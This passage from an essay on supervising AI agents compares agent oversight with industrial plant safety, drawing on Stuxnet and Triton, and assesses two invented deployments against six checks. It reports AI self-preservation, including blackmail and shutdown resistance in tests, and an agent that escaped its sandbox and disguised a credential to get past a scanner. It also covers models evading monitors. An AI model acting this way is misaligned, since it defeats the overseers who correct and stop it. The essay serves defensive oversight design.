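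The best-known evidence that AI systems have a goal of staying in operation comes from Anthropic. As Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 read fictional emails saying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *ai self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a LessWrong post, adds that the threat of replacement alone sometimes led to blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and that explicit warnings in the prompt did not end it. Palisade also found that the models it warned would "never run again" all resisted shutdown more, though it thought they probably recognised the situation as fiction.

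By contrast, Gemini went along with its own replacement in all 1,000 runs. Several agents in the Hugging Face incident volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep running, but it is only moderate evidence against one, because many of those volunteers thought they had already failed and the model still exists after a run ends.

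More tests of the same type won't settle the matter, because a model with a goal of staying in operation might comply whenever a situation looked like a test. METR has proposed that outside investigators get much deeper access after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, they would run the models themselves, search the training data for similar episodes and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes. They could test whether the behaviour comes from imitation by removing stories about machines, or from learned persistence by removing training tasks that rewarded finishing no matter what.

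A developer needs to know why a model resists stopping in order to repair it, but an overseer whose agent won't stop has much the same problem under all four explanations. If a company tells 1,000 agents to stop and 2.56% resist, about 26 will still be running. Better instructions should reduce that number, but Perez observes that an instruction, however firm, is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

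He also notes that a model can only produce output, and that resistance takes effect when the program running the model acts on that output. If the overseer sends the stop command to that program, and the agent cannot alter the program, the model's output will have no effect.

### Stuxnet and Triton

Plant operators have faced deception too, though from outside attackers. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast to separate the lighter form of uranium from the heavier. One version closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges, and a later one changed their speed.

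Ralph Langner, a control-system specialist who analysed the Stuxnet code, found that the version attacking the valves recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and played them back in a loop during the attack. The plant therefore looked normal to its operators, and any alarm that relied on the same readings would have stayed silent. These false readings were deliberate, unlike the one from the flooded instrument at Texas City. Outside analysts estimate that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

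In the Triton attack of 2017, attackers entered the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tampered with its safety controllers, which operate the interlocks. If they had disabled these controllers unnoticed, a later fault could have become an accident with nothing to stop it. Instead, an internal check in the controllers failed during the tampering, and they shut the plant down, as engineers had designed them to do. This led to the discovery of the attack. FireEye, the security company that investigated, thought the attackers had triggered the shutdown by mistake.

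The safety controllers had a physical key that blocks changes to their program, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes. Separate equipment is therefore not enough if people leave a way into it.

Once engineers remove an attacker's code, the controller reports accurately again. An AI agent under supervision can produce the false record itself, so there may be no intruder to remove. That makes independent instruments more important for agents than for most plants. At Natanz, a pressure gauge with its own wiring and dial would have contradicted the looped readings.

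Suppose an agent's transcript shows 12 connections to outside websites in an hour, while a firewall on a machine the agent can't reach has counted 900. The overseer knows the transcript is incomplete without knowing what the agent was doing. A tank's operator can catch a bad level gauge in much the same way, by comparing its readings with the flow in and out of the tank. Other companies' records, such as a cloud provider's bill or a bank's list of payments, can provide the same kind of check.

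Whoever reads the records has to be independent too. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious. They could not rule out that the model had lied to them. A model from another company would have been more independent.

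People are not a dependable substitute for an automatic stop. Perez cites exercises in which models got past their human monitors, as much because the monitors had become inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilful. An agent should therefore pause automatically when its transcript disagrees with the firewall's records. At the Saudi plant, a failed check in the safety controllers similarly shut down the process before anyone knew there was an attack.

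## Two AI deployments put through the checks

Most of the six checks can't be answered for AI agents in general, because the answers depend on an agent's tools, its work and who is watching it. The two deployments below are invented but realistic, and all their figures are illustrative.

A wholesaler receives 600 invoices every working day and uses an agent to match them to its orders. The agent can read a folder of invoices, look up orders and suppliers in a database, and put draft payments in a queue. It starts at 7 a.m. and finishes by 8. The payment system holds the drafts until 8 a.m. on the next working day, then sends the money. A program picks 60 of the invoices at random for three clerks to match by hand, and the agent handles the other 540.

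A battery maker gives a research agent the harder job of finding electrolytes (the liquids inside a battery) that might make its batteries last longer. For five days the agent reads papers, downloads data, writes simulations and runs them on rented computers. It has open internet access, a password for the company's code and a budget of $2,000. One researcher checks on it twice a day. The agent takes an action every 20 seconds on average, or 21,600 in all. Reviewing each action for half a minute would take the researcher 180 hours.

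### The results

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Invoice agent | Research agent | Sign that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the possible states bounded? | A list of what each tool can change, and an attempt to break the limits from inside | Yes: draft payments in a queue | No: anything it can reach online | The agent changes something that isn't on the list |
| Is the purpose fixed, and can people tell whether the system meets it? | A written definition of success, tried out on past cases | Yes: the invoice agrees with an unpaid order | Partly: the question is fixed, but "promising" is a judgement | Competent people disagree about a result |
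| Can someone predict the response to an action? | A trial in which the overseer writes down the expected effect, then intervenes | Yes: cancelling a draft stops the payment | Partly: files are predictable, outside people and services aren't | The effect differs from the written prediction |
| Is there time to act? | The process safety time for the worst action, and a timed drill | Yes: at least 24 hours | Yes for most work on its own machines, no for messages and uploads | The drill uses more than half the time available |
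| Is there a manual baseline? | Recent speed and error rates for people working without the agent | Yes, for about six weeks | Slow, but the company can abandon the task | People are slower or less accurate than at the last trial |
| Is the system indifferent to takeover? | Matched runs with and without news of a shutdown, and a test of whether the agent can reach the stop mechanism | Probably, and it can't reach the mechanism | Unknown | Its behaviour changes with the news |

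The wholesaler's clerks start at 9 and finish reviewing suspicious drafts by 1 p.m., five hours after the agent stops. This is well under half of the 24 hours, so it satisfies Bridges' rule. The "yes" still depends on the payment system's calendar. If the calendar leaves out a public holiday, the agent runs as usual that morning and the money goes out the next morning before any clerk has reviewed the drafts.

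The six weeks come from the clerks' capacity. If they drop their other work, each can match 70 invoices a day, for a total of 210, or 35% of what arrives. On working day 30 without the agent, they would be matching invoices that arrived around working day 10. Those invoices would be 20 working days old, which is roughly when a supplier's 30-day payment terms run out.

The research agent's "partly" rating for purpose may be generous. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that staff had told to post its results only on an internal channel. The benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish results openly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up at that point. Both instructions were in writing,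 and a person would have known which one took priority.

### Independent safeguards

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026 and called for AI laboratories to be more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems to catch human error. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he also wants a new science of controlling agents, so he evidently doesn't think copying those industries is enough. Some plant practices do transfer to AI oversight, but usually only under certain conditions.

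The wholesaler can have something like Yokkaichi's interlocks if its payment system rejects duplicates, sends any draft above $20,000 to a clerk, and looks up the order itself. If the payment system relies on the agent's summary of the order, one mistake gets past both the agent and the payment system.

The battery maker can put a firewall and a spending cap where the agent can't change them, but it also has to check what each safeguard measures. OpenAI's long-running model got around a scanner that blocked credentials by disguising the credential so that the scanner would miss it. The solvent tank's high-level switch doesn't have this weakness, because it responds to the liquid level itself.

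OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session. When the company replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to end every program the model had permission to end. It failed only because it timed out, so a process plant would probably not call it minor.

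OpenAI has since gone further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says the responsible approach is to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The battery maker could do something similar by giving its agent stored copies of papers and software packages. The agent would then miss anything nobody had copied, and the store would need testing. OpenAI's rule covers training, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, so it doesn't follow that every finished agent should stay offline. But a company with one part-time overseer has less protection than OpenAI and should probably start with its agent offline.

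### Authority in stages

The learned controller at Yokkaichi made recommendations for six months before it controlled any valves. The wholesaler can do much the same. Its clerks can enter the agent's matches for a month, then let it draft payments under $500, and later all payments. This works as long as new invoices resemble the earlier ones.

The research agent's work doesn't repeat like that, so a good first day is weak evidence about the fifth. Releasing a model in stages can still help, as OpenAI's experience with its long-running model shows. The company gave a limited group of staff access, saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and paused access. It turned those failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer runs, and restored limited access. As of 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

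That supports staging as a way to find problems, but it doesn't show that the first stage was safe, because OpenAI had limited who could use the model without reliably limiting what it could reach. By the time the company withdrew the published results, other people were already using them in their own entries. Nobody was hurt, since the results were a useful training trick, but they could have been someone's private data.

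Staging also needs somebody who can reverse it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied AI developers' public safety documents and found a named role with authority to expand a deployment, but none with authority to shrink it. Developers may well have such a role internally. A company using an agent should be able to name the person with authority to scale it back.

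### Limits on rate and scope

In August OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert indicates a breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers.

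An hour is much better than the eight days that passed in the Hugging Face intrusion, and it would have been fast enough to interrupt those agents during the 13 hours they took to gain wide administrative access. But the battery maker's agent would take 180 actions in an hour, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Under Bainbridge's rule, an automatic system has to block or delay actions that fast.

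The battery maker could let its agent read freely but hold any action that changes the outside world for the researcher's approval. If 1% of actions need approval, the researcher has about 43 a day to review, which takes about an hour and a half at two minutes each. The two kinds of action are hard to tell apart, because a web request that appears only to fetch a page can send out company data in the address. The wholesaler's case is easier, because a cap on total daily payments protects against most of what could go badly wrong.

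### Practice without the automation

Handling a tenth of the invoices keeps the clerks' skills fresh, as long as that tenth is chosen at random. If the agent passes them only the invoices it can't handle, they practise exceptions and lose speed on ordinary work. The company can also use the random sample to check the agent's accuracy. If the agent matches the same 60 invoices a day without paying them, the company can compare about 1,200 pairs of answers a month, and an agent that makes one mistake in 200 should make about six mistakes in that time.

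The researcher can rerun a simulation by hand now and then, which preserves the ability to check a piece of the work but not to produce five days of it.

Keeping people's skills up is the practice with the least support in what the laboratories did in 2026. OpenAI's September guidelines for training concentrate on alignment, containment and monitoring, none of which maintains those skills. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If that happens, the people who might have to contain a model without AI help will get less practice at doing so.

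### Refusing to run

The research agent, with open internet access and one part-time overseer, fails the check that most of the others depend on. The battery maker should refuse to run that version and ask whether a restricted one would still be useful. Plants use a safety case to help make such decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

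OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen behaviour.

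The procedure includes ways to challenge and stop a training run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, a second team member writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. In June, on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. The automatic pause would have helped then only if the warning had counted as a priority alert and nobody had acknowledged it.

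The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. The words "in a given context" are still a problem for a general-purpose model, because OpenAI doesn't know what its customers will use it for. The wholesaler, by contrast, could write its safety case in a few pages because it knows what the agent will do all day.

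A refusal also has to withstand commercial pressure. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to train the same base model further and release later versions. A plant would reasonably do the same with a faulty unit. None of these episodes tested the harder case of a system that no amount of further work makes safe.

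OpenAI says that pausing training hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In December it proposed that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, but it did not say who would enforce this.

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

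### Whether supervision is possible at all

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) would divide these measures differently. It uses "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs, such as fixed limits or a person who approves each step. It uses "oversight" for governance and for work that detects failures, repairs the damage or discourages future failures. Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control, so a clerk who spots a wrong draft still needs a way to cancel it.

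Control requires either limits fully defined in advance or a person who can judge what is allowed as it happens. Oversight requires people who understand the system well enough to detect its failures. The wholesaler has all of this, but the battery maker lacks the defined limits. Manheim and Homewood also apply a stricter standard for live judgement than the table does. They say that watching a language model change complex software in real time isn't meaningful oversight, because even the developers often don't understand what a change will do. On that view, the table overrates the research agent by listing files as predictable, because an overseer can predict that a deleted file will be gone but not always what will stop working without it.

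They would also object that the table should assess risks instead of systems. Their proposed form for documenting a safeguard covers which risks the safeguard addresses, what has to be true for it to work, how it can fail and when someone will review it. The objection is fair because the 24-hour hold protects the wholesaler against a wrong payment but does nothing for a supplier whose valid invoice the agent has rejected. An assessor should therefore repeat the time check for each serious kind of harm.

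Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure. If the wholesaler's checks cover 90% of wrong payments and detect 80% of those, and the clerks stop 95% of the detected ones in time, the company prevents about 68% of wrong payments. The battery maker can't do this calculation, because nobody knows the full set of harms its checks are supposed to cover.

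### Accident models and slow drift

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies an accident model called STAMP to AI. In this model, harm occurs when inadequate control lets a system leave its safe limits, even if every component did what its designers intended. The paper uses the model through a method called STPA. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the states that could lead to them, diagrams who controls what and what feedback they get, and then asks how each command could cause harm.

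Carlucci and colleagues did this for an imaginary coding agent inside an AI company. One of the dangers they found was a stop command that arrives too late, because the organisation takes too long to decide or the warning is waiting in a queue. The table shows the same danger for the research agent's uploads. Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP for their analysis, partly because it isn't designed for adversaries, but it is still useful for the invoice agent.

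Carlucci and colleagues' more serious disagreement with the table is that it records only one day's answers. They used a third method, FRAM, to ask how sound controls could decay through ordinary work. Suppose suppliers complain about slow payment, so the wholesaler cuts the hold to four hours. The clerks tire of trivial warnings, so a manager widens the price tolerance. In a busy season, the clerks' share of the invoices falls from a tenth to a twentieth. Each decision is sensible, but together they leave less time, fewer warnings and less practice. Replacing the model can do similar damage overnight, because the wholesaler tuned its checks to the old one.

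Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they can't tell whether such drift is happening at any AI company. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls, which is a poor assumption for an agent that disguises a credential. Barrett and colleagues set aside alignment and the question of whether a system should run at all, so their framework offers little help with the sixth check or refusal. The point about drift is still valid, though, and the remedy takes little effort. An assessor should repeat the checks on fixed dates and whenever the model, the tools or the work changes.

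### Stop switches and rollbacks

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that two familiar tools, emergency stops and rollbacks, will work for agents. They argue that someone must specify in advance what should trigger an emergency stop, which is often impossible when an agent meets new situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, but an agent's actions may be irreversible.

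They are right that rollback doesn't work for the research agent, as the table shows, because nobody can recall its messages. Their argument about stopping seems too strong. The tank's high-level switch shows that a trigger doesn't have to anticipate the event, and a person can also stop the agent on suspicion alone. For the invoice agent, both rollback and stopping work, because the safe state is an unsent payment.

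Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap in the EU's AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it, but may leave some of the oversight measures to the customer. The customer has to appoint competent overseers and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige it to put in place the measures left to it. The wholesaler's and battery maker's agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so even the provider's duty wouldn't apply. The wholesaler itself would have to ask for the 24-hour hold.
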